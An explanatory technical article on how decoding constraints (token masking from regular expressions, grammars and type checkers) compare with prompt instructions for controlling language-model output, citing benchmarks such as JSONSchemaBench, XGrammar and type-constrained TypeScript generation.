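# Decoding constraints and prompt instructions as controls on what a language model writes

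## Where an instruction and a constraint act on a language model

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a question or a half-written document, it produces a likely continuation, and chatbots, coding assistants and software agents all rest on that one operation. People who use such models often need the output to obey a rule: a reply in a fixed format, a program that compiles, a text without certain words. They can apply the rule in two places. A prompt instruction states it in the model's input, in ordinary language, next to the task. A decoding constraint leaves the input alone. It sets a second program beside the model, and that program inspects the text as it grows and removes continuations that would break the rule. ("Decoding" is the field's word for turning a model's probabilities into text.)

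Interest in constraints has grown because so much model output now goes to machines, such as the controllers and web services that *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) gives as examples. A web service will usually reject a whole message if a bracket is missing, whereas a person can read past the error.

### One token at a time

Language models write in tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts the usual vocabulary size at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Most are complete words, and roughly a third are fragments of words.

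At each step the model takes in everything so far, the prompt plus its own output, and computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. These raw scores, or logits, can be any size, positive or negative. A standard formula called softmax turns them into probabilities that sum to one. If $\ell(v)$ is the score of token $v$, its probability is

$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(\ell(v))}{\sum_{w} \exp(\ell(w))}$$

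where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In Barolo's illustration, the words "The study found that" might leave 8% on "participants", 6% on "women" and 5% on "men", with the remainder spread thinly over thousands of other tokens.

A decoding method then selects the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same input always gives the same output, and the prose tends to be repetitive. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how likely it is to draw less probable tokens. The chosen token is added to the text and the process repeats. It stops when the chosen token is a special end-of-text token, which has a probability at each step like any other token, or when the text reaches a length limit.

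At each step, the model scores the possible next tokens, and ordinary software then chooses one. Anyone who controls that software can impose a constraint by changing the list of candidates before it chooses. An instruction has to act earlier, by influencing how the model computes the scores.

### A worked example with five tokens

Suppose a model is filling in a list of colours for a form that accepts only green, blue and yellow. Its whole vocabulary is "purple", "green", "yellow", "blue" and the end-of-text token. It has written "blue" and is about to choose the next token. The numbers below are invented.

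| Next token | No control | Instruction | Mask | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| purple (forbidden) | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| green | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| yellow | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| blue | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| end-of-text | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The instruction "use only green, blue and yellow" works well here, cutting the probability of the forbidden token "purple" to 0.1, a sixth of what it was. But over 100 such independent choices, the instructed model still writes "purple" about 10 times. The chance of no errors in all 100 is 0.9 to the hundredth power, or about 1 in 38,000. Even a far better instruction that reduced the probability of "purple" to 0.001 would still produce at least one error in roughly a tenth of such runs.

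No wording can close the gap completely, because softmax gives every token with a finite score a probability above zero. Masking closes it by acting after softmax. If $A$ is the set of tokens the rule allows at this step, the masked probability is

$$q(v) = \frac{p(v)}{\sum_{w \in A} p(w)} \ \text{ if } v \in A, \qquad q(v) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

The allowed tokens in the example have a combined probability of 0.40, so "green" rises from 0.20 to 0.20/0.40 = 0.50. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, describe the same operation as adding minus infinity to the score of each disallowed token, then applying softmax as usual. Software can also draw a token first and check it. If the token is disallowed, the software sets its probability to zero, rescales the rest and draws again. An allowed token has the same chance of being chosen under either method, and neither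 requires a second run of the model, since the scores have already been computed.

In the table, the mask also leaves "green" exactly twice as likely as "yellow", as it was with no control. The instruction changed that ratio because the model processed it as input, so it could affect everything the model computed. A mask carries no information about which allowed token is better. (Rescaling at each step also differs from restricting the model's probabilities over whole outputs, which is a separate problem with its own literature.) An instruction and a mask can be used together, as in the last column.

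If the software always took the most probable token (greedy decoding), the model would write "green" every time with the instruction and "purple" every time without it. Top-k sampling, which draws only from the k most probable tokens, can also exclude a forbidden token if the instruction pushes it below the top k. An instruction can therefore be sufficient in a given case, depending on where the forbidden token ranks at that step, for that model and that wording.

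A model's ranking of possible next tokens can be hard to change with an instruction. In *Decode-Time Grammars*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write programs in TileLang, a small language for numerical code on graphics processors. Without a constraint, every sample used `T.Buffer`, a name from a related language, instead of TileLang's `T.Tensor`. They argue that an instruction to use the right name can lower the error rate, but it has to overcome the model's strong tendency to write the wrong one, and it competes with everything else in a long prompt. A constraint can remove `T.Buffer` from the candidates just as easily when its probability is 0.9 as when it is 0.0001.

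Two comparisons on real tasks are consistent with the invented numbers. Geng and colleagues gave a one-billion-parameter Llama model an instruction and two worked examples, and asked for records in a prescribed format. This setup, which did not enforce the format, had the lowest compliance rate of all those they compared. A larger model would presumably have complied more often, so the result is not a reliable estimate of the gap in current systems. Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, tested several models on code that calls web services. Including the service's documentation in the prompt reduced the number of invented addresses and arguments. A constraint built from the same documentation eliminated illegal ones.

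### Judging an unfinished text

The masking formula takes the set $A$ as given. Finding $A$ is the hard part, and a program called the checker does it. For each candidate token, the checker tests whether adding it to the text would leave a viable prefix, which is an unfinished text with at least one allowed completion.

*ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with the toy task of writing a sum of odd numbers whose total is even. Suppose the model has written `1+2`. This breaks the rule, since 2 is even, but it is a viable prefix because the next digits could make it `1+221`. If the next token were a plus sign, the 2 would become final and no completion could succeed, so the checker must rule that token out. Ordinary software for checking programs can't do this unaided. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) points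 out that a standard parser or type checker judges whether a text is already a correct program, so it would reject nearly every half-written one.

The checker applies a stricter test to the end-of-text token, allowing it only when the text so far is acceptable as a complete output. The text begins as a viable prefix, and the two tests together guarantee that each new token keeps it viable and that it can end only where it obeys the rule. This guarantee doesn't cover a text that reaches the length limit first.

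All of this assumes that the checker is sound, meaning it never accepts an unacceptable output, and complete, meaning it never rejects an acceptable one.

Mündler and colleagues give an example of unsoundness. In the programming language TypeScript, the function `parseInt` expects text as its first argument. The model CodeLlama 34B had written `parseInt(num`, where `num` was a number, and continued with `, 10)`. The line is syntactically correct, so a checker that checks only syntax accepts it, but the program fails to compile. The continuation `.toString()`, which turns the number into text, would have been valid.

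Nagy and colleagues illustrate incompleteness with the unfinished expression `1 + myString`. If the rules forbid adding a number to text, a checker that treats the expression as finished will reject it. But the next characters could make it `1 + myString.length`, which adds two numbers. Rejecting the prefix prevents the model from writing any program that begins with it.

Incompleteness is probably harder to notice than unsoundness, because an incomplete checker still produces valid output, just not what the model would otherwise have written. The failures an unsound checker produces will eventually be reported by a compiler or a user. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025) found in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* that existing tools mask tokens they should allow. Geng and colleagues define "true coverage" of a format as permitting every compliant output and rejecting every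 other, so a checker with true coverage is both sound and complete. Testing can't establish true coverage because a format usually allows infinitely many outputs, so they counted how many real formats each tool handled correctly in practice. The best tool supported twice as many as the worst.

For some rules, the designer has to choose between a sound checker and a complete one. The TypeScript checker of Mündler and colleagues is sound but incomplete. To guarantee that it finishes, it gives up on very complicated types and so forbids a few correct programs. Nagy and colleagues built a type checker that is complete but not sound, and they note that no checker for their version of the problem can be both. Their system still never returns a badly typed program, because it checks the finished text again before returning it. However, because the checker is unsound, the system spends time on prefixes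 that cannot be completed into a well-typed program.

### Neighbouring methods

Several other techniques also steer what a model writes, and it is easy to confuse them with decoding constraints.

A program can check the output after the model finishes and have the model start again if the check fails. The pure form of this method, rejection sampling, is as strict as a mask about the output it returns, but each failure discards a complete output. In the colour example, the instructed model would need about 38,000 attempts, on average, to make 100 clean choices in a row.

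Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the desired behaviour, which changes its weights and therefore its scores. Maninger and colleagues decided against fine-tuning for web services because it needs good training data and the fine-tuned model goes out of date whenever a service changes.

Classifier-guided reweighting uses a second model to score how well each candidate token fits some quality, such as politeness, and raises or lowers the token's probability accordingly. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) groups this with rule-based masking as "guided decoding". Mathematically, masking is the special case of reweighting that multiplies each token's probability by zero or one before rescaling.

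Changing internal activations means editing the numbers the network computes as it runs, for instance by adding a "steering vector" that pushes the text towards a certain style. The edit happens before the network computes scores for the possible next tokens, so its effect on any particular token is indirect.

The important distinction is between methods that make a token unlikely and methods that make it impossible. Zhang and colleagues place prompting, fine-tuning and reweighting in the first group. Activation editing belongs there too, since it also leaves the scores finite.

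### Three families of constraint

Rules differ in how early a violation can be detected. Computer scientists who study running programs distinguish safety properties from liveness properties, as *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) explains. A safety property states that something bad never happens, and any violation shows within a finite stretch of behaviour. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, which no finite stretch can refute. "Never mention the price" is a safety rule for a text, because the text fails as soon as the price appears. "Mention the price somewhere" is a liveness rule. No unfinished text violates it, so the only token a checker has reason to mask is the end-of-text token, which it can block until the price appears.

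The test for any constraint is therefore whether a program can recognise a violation from an unfinished text. The result differs across three families of rule.

Syntax covers the shape of a text, such as matched brackets, commas in the right places, and fields in the right order. A checker can usually verify it. Nagy and colleagues note that a checker can be both sound and complete when a formal grammar describes the format.

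Signatures, types and meaning concern what the parts of a program refer to and do. A signature lists the arguments a function accepts, and a type specifies what kind of value something is. Whether a name is legal at some point depends on what the program declared earlier, and whether an expression is legal may depend on what comes next, as with `1 + myString`. A decoder can still enforce some rules about meaning token by token if the rules require proof in advance. In an example from *AGDecode* (2026), the model may divide by `num` only where the decoder can already establish that `num` is not zero. Zhang and colleagues say that a mask like theirs cannot enforce that a finished program computes the right answer.

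Tokenization complicates even banned content, which looks like the easiest family because a forbidden word, once written, stays in the text whatever follows. If the vocabulary splits "purple" into "pur" and "ple", then "pur" is a viable prefix, since "purchase" and "pursue" begin the same way. The checker can therefore act only when the model is about to write "ple", and the sentence then has to continue from "pur".

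## Syntax constraints and how a grammar becomes a list of allowed tokens

Geng and colleagues note that most tools for enforcing syntax now take their rules as JSON Schemas. JSON is a text format for data. An object in JSON is enclosed in curly brackets and pairs names with values, as in `{"x": 7}`. A JSON Schema is a separate document that lists the names an object must contain and the kind of value that belongs to each. To enforce a schema, a tool must find the allowed tokens again at every step, in the few milliseconds the model needs to compute its scores.

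### From a pattern to a table

Regular expressions, which are patterns for text, are the simplest rules to enforce. The pattern `[0-9]*` matches any run of digits (including none) and `\.?` matches an optional decimal point, so `([0-9]*)?\.?[0-9]*` matches numbers such as 3.14.

Standard software can turn such a pattern into a finite automaton, a finite set of states with a list of moves between them. The automaton reads a text one character at a time and follows the move listed for that character in its current state. If there is no such move, the match fails. The text matches if the automaton finishes in an accepting state. The current state records everything about the text so far that affects whether the rest can match, so the automaton never has to reread the text.

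Such a checker could still be slow, because it would have to try every token in the vocabulary at every step. Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, moved that work to a preparation stage and released the method as a library called Outlines. Their program starts the automaton in each state, feeds it the characters of each token, and records which tokens the automaton can read to the end.

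*Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) states the idea precisely. A state is live if some path leads from it to an accepting state, and dead if none does. Write $\delta^*(q, w)$ for the state that the automaton reaches from state $q$ after reading all the characters of token $w$. The allowed tokens in state $q$ are then

$$V_{\text{valid}}(q) = \{\, w \in V : \delta^*(q, w) \text{ is live} \,\}$$

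where $V$ is the vocabulary. A text that leaves the automaton in a live state is a viable prefix, so this table gives a checker that is both sound and complete for the pattern. During generation the checker only looks up a row, which on average takes the same time however large the vocabulary is.

Willard and Louf illustrate the table with the number pattern above and a vocabulary of five tokens: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1".

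| State | Example of text so far | Allowed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (nothing) | ".", "42", ".2", "1" |
| 1 | 1 | ".", "42", ".2", "1" |
| 2 | . | "42", "1" |
| 3 | .2 | "42", "1" |

Once the model has written ".2", the number already has its decimal point, so both tokens that contain a point are removed from the list. Every part of this pattern is optional, so the end-of-text token is allowed in all four states, and the model could stop after a lone "." or before writing anything. The mask enforces the pattern exactly as written, so a loose pattern allows outputs like these.

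### Nested structure and the stack

A finite automaton can't count without limit, because it has a finite number of states. JSON requires unlimited counting, because objects can be nested to any depth and every opening bracket needs a closing one. For example, no finite automaton can fully enforce the web page schema in OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), because each component has a list of children that are components of the same kind.

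The usual solution is a context-free grammar, a set of named rules that can refer to one another and to themselves. For JSON, one rule might define a value as an object, a string or a number, and another might define an object as a pair of curly brackets around named values. Because the two rules refer to each other, objects can contain other objects. A parser, the program that reads text according to such a grammar, keeps a list called a stack of the rules it has started but not finished. It adds an entry when it enters a nested rule and removes that entry when it leaves the rule.

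Suppose a schema requires an object with a single field `point`, whose value is an object with a single numeric field `x`. The trace below uses invented but realistic token boundaries and omits optional spaces.

| Text so far | Open objects | Some allowed tokens | Some masked tokens | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | none | `{`, `{"` | `[`, `Sure` | `{"` |
| `{"` | outer | `po`, `point` | `x`, `name` | `point` |
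| `{"point` | outer | `"`, `":` | `s`, `}` | `":` |
| `{"point":` | outer | `{`, `{"` | `7`, `"` | `{"` |
| `{"point":{"` | outer, inner | `x` | `point`, `y` | `x` |
| `{"point":{"x` | outer, inner | `"`, `":` | `}` | `":` |
| `{"point":{"x":` | outer, inner | `7`, `12`, `-` | `"`, `}` | `7` |
| `{"point":{"x":7` | outer, inner | `1`, `.`, `}`, `}}` | `,`, `}}}`, end-of-text | `}}` |
| `{"point":{"x":7}}` | none | end-of-text | `}`, `,` | end-of-text |

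The model writes `{"` twice, and different names are legal each time because the stack differs. After the 7, the number might end or continue as 71, so digits and closing brackets are both legal. The token `}}` is legal because two objects are open, and `}}}` would close one too many.

This schema never nests more than two levels deep, so a finite automaton could enforce it too. Outlines uses this approach, converting JSON schemas into regular expressions.

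### Keeping the mask fast

A complete table of allowed tokens cannot be prepared in advance, because the stack can be any length and so has infinitely many possible states. Early systems instead determined the allowed tokens during generation. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev, 2024) describes PICARD (2021) and a 2023 system by Saibo Geng and others as running a parser in step with the model and, at worst, testing the whole vocabulary before every token.

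Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *XGrammar*, found that most of this testing was unnecessary. In the trace, the token `1` after the 7 continues the number, which is legal whatever objects are open. The legality of such a token depends only on the parser's position within the current rule, and there are finitely many positions, so XGrammar can store the answers beforehand. The token `}}` ends the current rule, so its legality depends on what lies beneath that rule in the stack. With a JSON grammar and Llama 3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, only 1,134 tokens were of this second kind. XGrammar cut this number to 120 by working out in advance what could follow each finished rule and rejecting tokens that continue in any other way.

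These steps and two simplifications of the automaton reduced the time to compute a mask from 66 milliseconds to 0.018 milliseconds. XGrammar also computes the mask on the CPU while the GPU runs the model. Llama 3.1 8B took 6.2 milliseconds per token without a schema and 6.3 with one.

Software agents made preparation slow again. An agent works through tool calls, which are messages naming a function and its arguments for other software to run, and each request may come with its own list of tools and therefore its own grammar. In *XGrammar-2*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated requests with 500 tools each, chosen at random from a pool of 1,908. No request could reuse a whole grammar from an earlier one, but 96% of the grammars' parts had appeared before. Their engine stores compiled parts for reuse and compiles the others only when generation reaches them, which cut preparation time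 from more than a second to about 10 milliseconds. The engine can also let the model write ordinary prose and apply a grammar only after a marker such as `<function=get_weather>`.

The remaining slowdown is modest. Li and colleagues put it at 6% or less. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found that a JSON constraint slowed generation by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27 for two eight-billion-parameter models on vLLM, a widely used serving program. Verma had predicted at least a twofold slowdown.

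### When tokens straddle grammar symbols

For large grammars, parsing usually has two stages. A program called a lexer first groups characters into symbols, such as a name, a number or a bracket. The parser then checks only the order of the symbols, which keeps its rules short. However, a language model's tokens can cross the boundaries between symbols. Willard and Louf give the example of a model that has written `def f`, the start of a function definition in the programming language Python, and might continue with the token `oo(`. That token completes the name `foo` and opens the bracket after it. A naive mask that permits only tokens lying within one symbol would exclude it.

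The model can still write `foo(` under such a mask by using `oo` and `(` as separate tokens. The same texts remain possible, and only some ways of dividing them into tokens are lost. But the model learned from text divided in the usual way, so it may give the unusual division such a low probability that a different allowed token becomes the most probable.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues show this happening when a model describes a person as a JSON object. Without a constraint, the model followed the opening bracket and line break with a token that joined white space to a quotation mark. The naive mask allowed white space and quotation marks only as separate tokens. The model wrote a tab and kept putting tabs around names and colons throughout the object, since each odd choice became part of the input for later tokens. On school mathematics problems with answers in JSON, the naive mask lowered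 Mistral 7B's accuracy from 41.5% to 30.8%. Under the same mask, Llama-2 13B got none right, apparently because it could not write a list of more than one object without the tokens that join a closing bracket to what follows.

Their system, DOMINO, handles tokens that cross symbol boundaries. Before generation, it takes each lexer state and each token and lists the symbols that the token would finish, pass through or begin, and it stores these lists as a tree. During generation, the parser walks the tree and discards branches that the grammar forbids. After `(12`, for instance, the first level of the tree gives more digits, `+` and `)`, and a deeper level gives `+1`, which ends one number and starts the next. Searching the full tree brought Mistral's accuracy to 41.8%, about the same as without a constraint. Looking only one level beyond the minimum gave 10%, which was worse than the naive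 mask.

DOMINO took 1 to 5 seconds to prepare most grammars and about 20 seconds to prepare the one for the programming language C. Mistral then wrote C at 0.78 times its unconstrained speed and JSON under a fixed schema at 1.77 times its unconstrained speed. The JSON was faster because DOMINO predicts several tokens ahead from what the model wrote earlier at the same point in the grammar, and the model can check all the predictions in a single run.

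The C grammar had only about 70 rules, according to Park and colleagues, who tested grammars of 353 to 520 rules for Go, Java and Python. SynCode, an earlier tool, prepares a table for every sequence of symbols up to a fixed length, although no single token could produce most of them. Park and colleagues' tool, GreatGramma, reduces this work by first finding the sequences that some token can produce. Many tokens produce the same sequence, so the parser has far fewer cases to test. A second table then converts each sequence that passes back into tokens.

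Their toy grammar shows how to check a token that spans two symbols. Symbol B is an `a` followed by one or more `b`s, symbol C is an `a` followed by one or more `c`s, and a valid text alternates between B and C, starting with B. At the start of a text, the token `aba` completes a B with `ab` and begins a new symbol with the final `a`. That `a` could begin either B or C, but the grammar requires a C there, so the token is allowed and the next character must be `c`.

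The costs for the Python grammar with Llama 3's vocabulary differ enormously between the tools:

| Tool | Preparation | Time per token |
|---|---|---|
| Outlines | 5 seconds | 13 seconds |
| SynCode | 46 minutes | 0.071 seconds |
| GreatGramma | 2.8 minutes | 0.030 seconds |

Across all grammars and vocabularies, GreatGramma took between 25 seconds and about 4 minutes to prepare, then 5 to 32 milliseconds per token. Outlines is impractical for these grammars because its grammar module, unlike its regular-expression module, tests each token during generation. XGrammar failed on all three languages because it either could not compile the grammar or crashed or looped while running. Its very short per-token times come from much smaller grammars, including one for a fragment of Python that ignores indentation.

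GreatGramma misreads some Java types because its lexer always takes the longest symbol it can find. It reads the last two characters of `List<List<T>>` as a single operator, `>>`, where Java expects two separate closing brackets. The Java grammar in the test left out such types.

### How much of JSON Schema the engines support

JSON is a small language, but JSON Schema has a long and growing list of features, such as minimum list lengths, text patterns and conditional requirements. Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas, most of them from real use, including function signatures, service interfaces and configuration files, and tested six engines on them. The four open-source engines (Guidance, Llamacpp, XGrammar and Outlines) all used the same one-billion-parameter Llama model. OpenAI and Google's Gemini used their own models, so their results are not strictly comparable with the others.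 Each engine had 40 seconds to prepare each schema and another 40 to generate the output.

The table shows the share of schemas for which the output complied. The GitHub schemas are classed as easy, medium or hard by size, from 10–30 fields for easy to 100–500 for hard.

| Engine | Function calls | GitHub easy | GitHub medium | GitHub hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (instruction only) | 90% | 65% | 38% | 13% |
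| Guidance | 96% | 86% | 69% | 41% |
| Llamacpp | 95% | 75% | 57% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 79% | 52% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 59% | 29% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 29% | 12% | 9% |

Enforcement made little difference on function calls, since even this very small model usually followed the schema when the prompt told it to. No engine succeeded on half of the hard schemas. Outlines did worse than a plain instruction on all three GitHub sets, mostly because it timed out. It took between 40 seconds and 10 minutes to process some common schema features.

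OpenAI's figures, by contrast, are low because its service rejected 91% of the hard schemas at the outset. Its output complied with every schema it accepted. XGrammar accepted 69% of the hard schemas, but its output complied with only 41% of those it accepted. An outright rejection is inconvenient, but the developer at least learns that there is no guarantee, which isn't clear when an engine accepts a schema and then ignores part of it.

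Geng and colleagues tested for that fault with the official JSON Schema test suite, which groups examples of valid and invalid data into 45 feature categories. XGrammar accepted invalid data in 38 categories and Guidance in one. Guidance, Llamacpp and Outlines more often failed to compile the schema, in 25, 37 and 42 categories respectively. The versions tested date from early 2025 or before, and later releases may support more features. Until support is complete, developers will have to choose between refusing unsupported features and ignoring them.

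The tools also differed in speed. On the function-call schemas, the model took 15.4 milliseconds per token without a constraint, about 30 with Llamacpp or Outlines, and 6.4 with Guidance. Guidance can be faster than unconstrained generation because it skips the model whenever the grammar allows only one continuation. In the trace above, everything from `point` to the colon before the 7 is fixed, so software can write it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that text inserted this way may again be split into different tokens from those the model would have chosen. Guidance partly compensates by removing the last token at each join and letting the model rewrite it.

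### Compliance with and without enforcement

In August 2024, OpenAI reported the effects of training and enforcement separately. On its own test of complex schemas, the older model gpt-4-0613 complied less than 40% of the time. The new gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which OpenAI had trained to understand complicated schemas, complied 93% of the time without enforcement and 100% with a mask built from a context-free grammar.

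Measurements from 2026 cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Li and colleagues used the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of tool calls, as did Verma. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) gave short puzzles to three models with fewer than two billion parameters and asked for the answers in JSON.

| Model | Test | Valid without enforcement | Valid with enforcement | Source |
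|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | BFCL v3 | 22% | 100% | Li and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-3B | BFCL v3 | 41% | 100% | Li and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BFCL v3 | 67% | 100% | Li and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BFCL v3 | 52% | 100% | Li and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BFCL v4 | 100% | 100% | Verma |
| Mistral-7B | BFCL v4 | 100% | 100% | Verma |
| Qwen3-8B | BFCL v4 | 84.5% | 100% | Verma |
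| Three models under 2B | Puzzles | 61.5% | 100% | Ray |

Llama-3.1-8B appears twice, at 67% and at 100%. Verma used a later version of the leaderboard and only its simple Python calls, along with requests that needed no call, which may account for much of the difference. Prompts and scoring rules could matter too. Ray's results vary just as widely within a single experiment. The same three models, asked for the same kind of JSON wrapper, produced valid output 99% of the time on puzzles about who holds which object and 33% of the time on arithmetic. In a separate calendar test, one of them produced valid output every time without enforcement. The compliance rate for a prompt instruction on one task is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another. Using a larger model doesn't reliably help, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama did worse than the 8-billion one. All these models are weak by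 late-2026 standards, and current frontier models probably comply far more often when simply asked.

The failures are often simple mistakes. Dong and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B added explanations around the requested output or gave the wrong type of value.

The 100% figures for tool calls apply only when the model makes a call, and a constraint can affect whether it does. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested models that had tools available, with and without a fixed schema for the reply. Without the schema, every open-weight model called a tool whenever it needed outside information. With the schema, none made a valid call in any session, although OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini still did. The open-weight models probably failed because the schema applied from the first token of the reply, which would mask the marker that opens a tool call.

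*Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) restricted models to a list of valid tool names. On one test, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate of choosing the right tool from 49.5% to 78.1%. On another, which included requests that no tool could serve, Qwen2.5-3B's reliability fell from 83.6% to 60.9%. The list included an option for "none", but the constraint seems to have pushed the model towards naming a tool anyway.

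### Where the guarantee stops

OpenAI's announcement limited its 100% guarantee to a subset of JSON Schema. The guarantee did not cover parallel function calls or replies in which the model refused an unsafe request. Refusals arrived in a separate field so that software could detect them. The first request with a new schema was also delayed while OpenAI prepared the grammar, usually by less than 10 seconds but sometimes by up to a minute.

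If an engine enforces only part of a schema it accepts, the rest is no more binding than a prompt instruction, so developers still need to validate the finished output and retry when it fails.

The remaining exception is the length limit, which can cut off the output of any engine, however complete its support. If generation stops at `{"point":{"x":7`, the output is a viable prefix but not valid JSON. The mask doesn't depend on how many tokens remain, and a grammar that permits unlimited white space between symbols would let the model fill the output with white space until it reaches the limit.

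How often this happens depends on the limit and the task. Verma gave Qwen3-8B mathematics problems to answer in ordinary text. A limit of 256 tokens cut off 59% of the answers, 512 tokens cut off 3%, and 1,024 cut off 0.2%. Models that reason at length before answering are more likely to be cut off. With reasoning switched on and a limit of 256 tokens, the same model used every token on reasoning and never began an answer, so a schema for the answer would have had nothing to constrain.

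## Signature, type and meaning constraints on generated code

A program can follow its language's grammar, which determines where brackets, commas and keywords may go, and still fail to compile. When Mündler and colleagues had six open-weight models write TypeScript, on average 6% of the compilation errors were syntax errors and 94% were type errors, such as passing a number to a function that expects text. They estimated that even if a syntax constraint made every program with a syntax error compile, the number of non-compiling programs would fall by only 9% on HumanEval and 5% on MBPP, two standard collections of short programming tasks with tests.

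### From a fixed header to a typed program

The simplest way to enforce part of a program's meaning is to have software write a function's signature at the start of the output and let the model continue from there. This requires no checker. One HumanEval task opens with `function largest_divisor(n: number): number {`, which declares that the function takes and returns a number. The signature is certain to be right, but the body can still contradict it. DeepSeek Coder 33B wrote a correct loop that returned the largest divisor it found, but wrote nothing after the loop. For a negative number the loop never runs, so the function returns no value and the TypeScript compiler rejects it.

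A signature constraint applies to the function calls that the model writes. Its checker has a list of existing functions and the arguments each one accepts, and it masks any token that doesn't fit the list while the model is writing a call. The checker is simple because it doesn't analyze the rest of the program, but as a result it cannot determine what a variable contains when the model passes one as an argument.

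A type constraint covers the whole program. Its checker records the type of each variable and function as the model declares it, then applies the language's typing rules to the code that follows. In the divisor task, the checker built by Mündler and colleagues prevented the function from ending until every code path returned a value. The model added `return 1;` after the loop, and the program compiled.

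Signature constraints came first. Synchromesh, a 2022 system by Gabriel Poesia and others, restricted database queries to columns that existed in the database. Li, Rahili and Zhao note in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) that Synchromesh rechecked the whole program after every token and covered only fairly simple languages. Monitor-guided decoding, from 2023, worked on general-purpose code but only at the dot in an expression such as `user.name`, where it allowed only members that the object has. It could still let through a long token that began with a valid name and ended with something invalid.

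### Calls to web services

Maninger and colleagues compared a signature constraint with information in the prompt, testing 24 open-weight models on writing code that calls web services. Their main test set has 395 tasks for Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack. Each service has a machine-readable specification that lists its endpoints and their parameters. An endpoint is an address plus the kind of request it accepts. In one setting, software searched the specification for the five endpoints most relevant to the task and put their documentation in the prompt. In another, software translated the specification into regular expressions and enforced them.

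The constraint narrows the options as the model writes the call. Once the model has chosen the kind of request, it can choose only addresses that accept that kind. The address then determines the possible parameters, and each parameter's name determines the type of its value. The checker also tracks which parameters the call already contains, so it can block duplicates and prevent the closing bracket until every required parameter is present.

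The table gives the average share of correct calls. In the last column, the software supplied the correct endpoint as fixed opening text, so the model wrote only the arguments.

| Control | Model writes the whole call | Model writes the arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 26% |
| Documentation in the prompt | 22% | about 26% |
| Constraint | 28% | 57% |

These averages omit models that wrote no runnable code in a given setting, so they don't cover exactly the same models. If anything, this understates the constraint's effect on whole calls, because all but one of the Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama 3.1 models wrote no runnable whole call until the constraint forced them to use the right syntax.

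Without any control, the models that could write runnable code invented 31% of their endpoints. Documentation reduced that rate by 82%, and the constraint reduced it to zero. The search included the right endpoint among its five results in 95% of tasks, so the models usually had the information they needed, but they often used details they didn't need as well. For example, every Asana endpoint accepts an optional parameter called `opt_pretty`, which formats the reply for human readers. The parameter appeared in every passage of Asana documentation, and the models frequently added it to calls that didn't need it.

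A signature constraint can't prevent this, because the parameter is legal. Adding documentation to the constraint improved results for whole calls by a further 43% on average but made the arguments-only results 14% worse. Documentation seems to help a model find the right endpoint, but on balance to make its arguments worse when the endpoint is already given.

The constraint also had drawbacks. The share of runnable code fell from 92% to 81% for whole calls, and from 98% to 85% for arguments only. Generation slowed from about 30 tokens per second to between 7 and 10, though Maninger and colleagues had not designed their prototype for speed. On 28 further tasks taken from real projects on GitHub, whole calls improved by 69% on average, but 6 of 23 models did worse. The checker also accepts only one way of writing a call, so models can't use the others that Axios, the JavaScript library in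 these tests, offers, such as `axios.request(...)`.

### What an unfinished expression can still become

Enforcing types across a whole program is harder. After `parseInt(num`, where the function needs a string and `num` is a number, the checker must determine whether some continuation can convert the number to a string. Mündler and colleagues do this in two steps.

The checker first lists the types the expression could have if the model only finished the current word. Suppose a program declares `x` as a number and `xy` as text. After `x`, the expression could be either, since the model may be halfway through `xy`. After `xy`, it can only be text.

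Next, the checker looks for a route from one of those types to the required type. Each step on the route is something the model could add to the end of the expression:

| Present type | Possible addition | Resulting type |
|---|---|---|
| number | `+ 1` | number |
| number | `.toString` | function that returns text |
| function that returns text | `()` | text |
| text | `.length` | number |

If $T$ is the present type and $G$ the required one, then

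$$\text{reach}(T, G) \iff T = G \ \text{ or } \ \text{reach}(S, G) \text{ for some type } S \text{ one step from } T.$$

The second and third rows lead from number to text, so a dot can follow `num`. A comma can't, because it would end the argument while its type is still number.

The checker marks the types it has visited to avoid loops, but that alone doesn't guarantee that the search will end. Every TypeScript function has a member called `valueOf`, which is itself a function that returns the original one, so following `valueOf` repeatedly produces endlessly nested function types. The checker therefore ignores a type that is more deeply nested than both the start and the goal, unless it contains a basic type that the search has not yet encountered. For example, when starting from a number, the checker explores a function that returns text but ignores one that returns a number.

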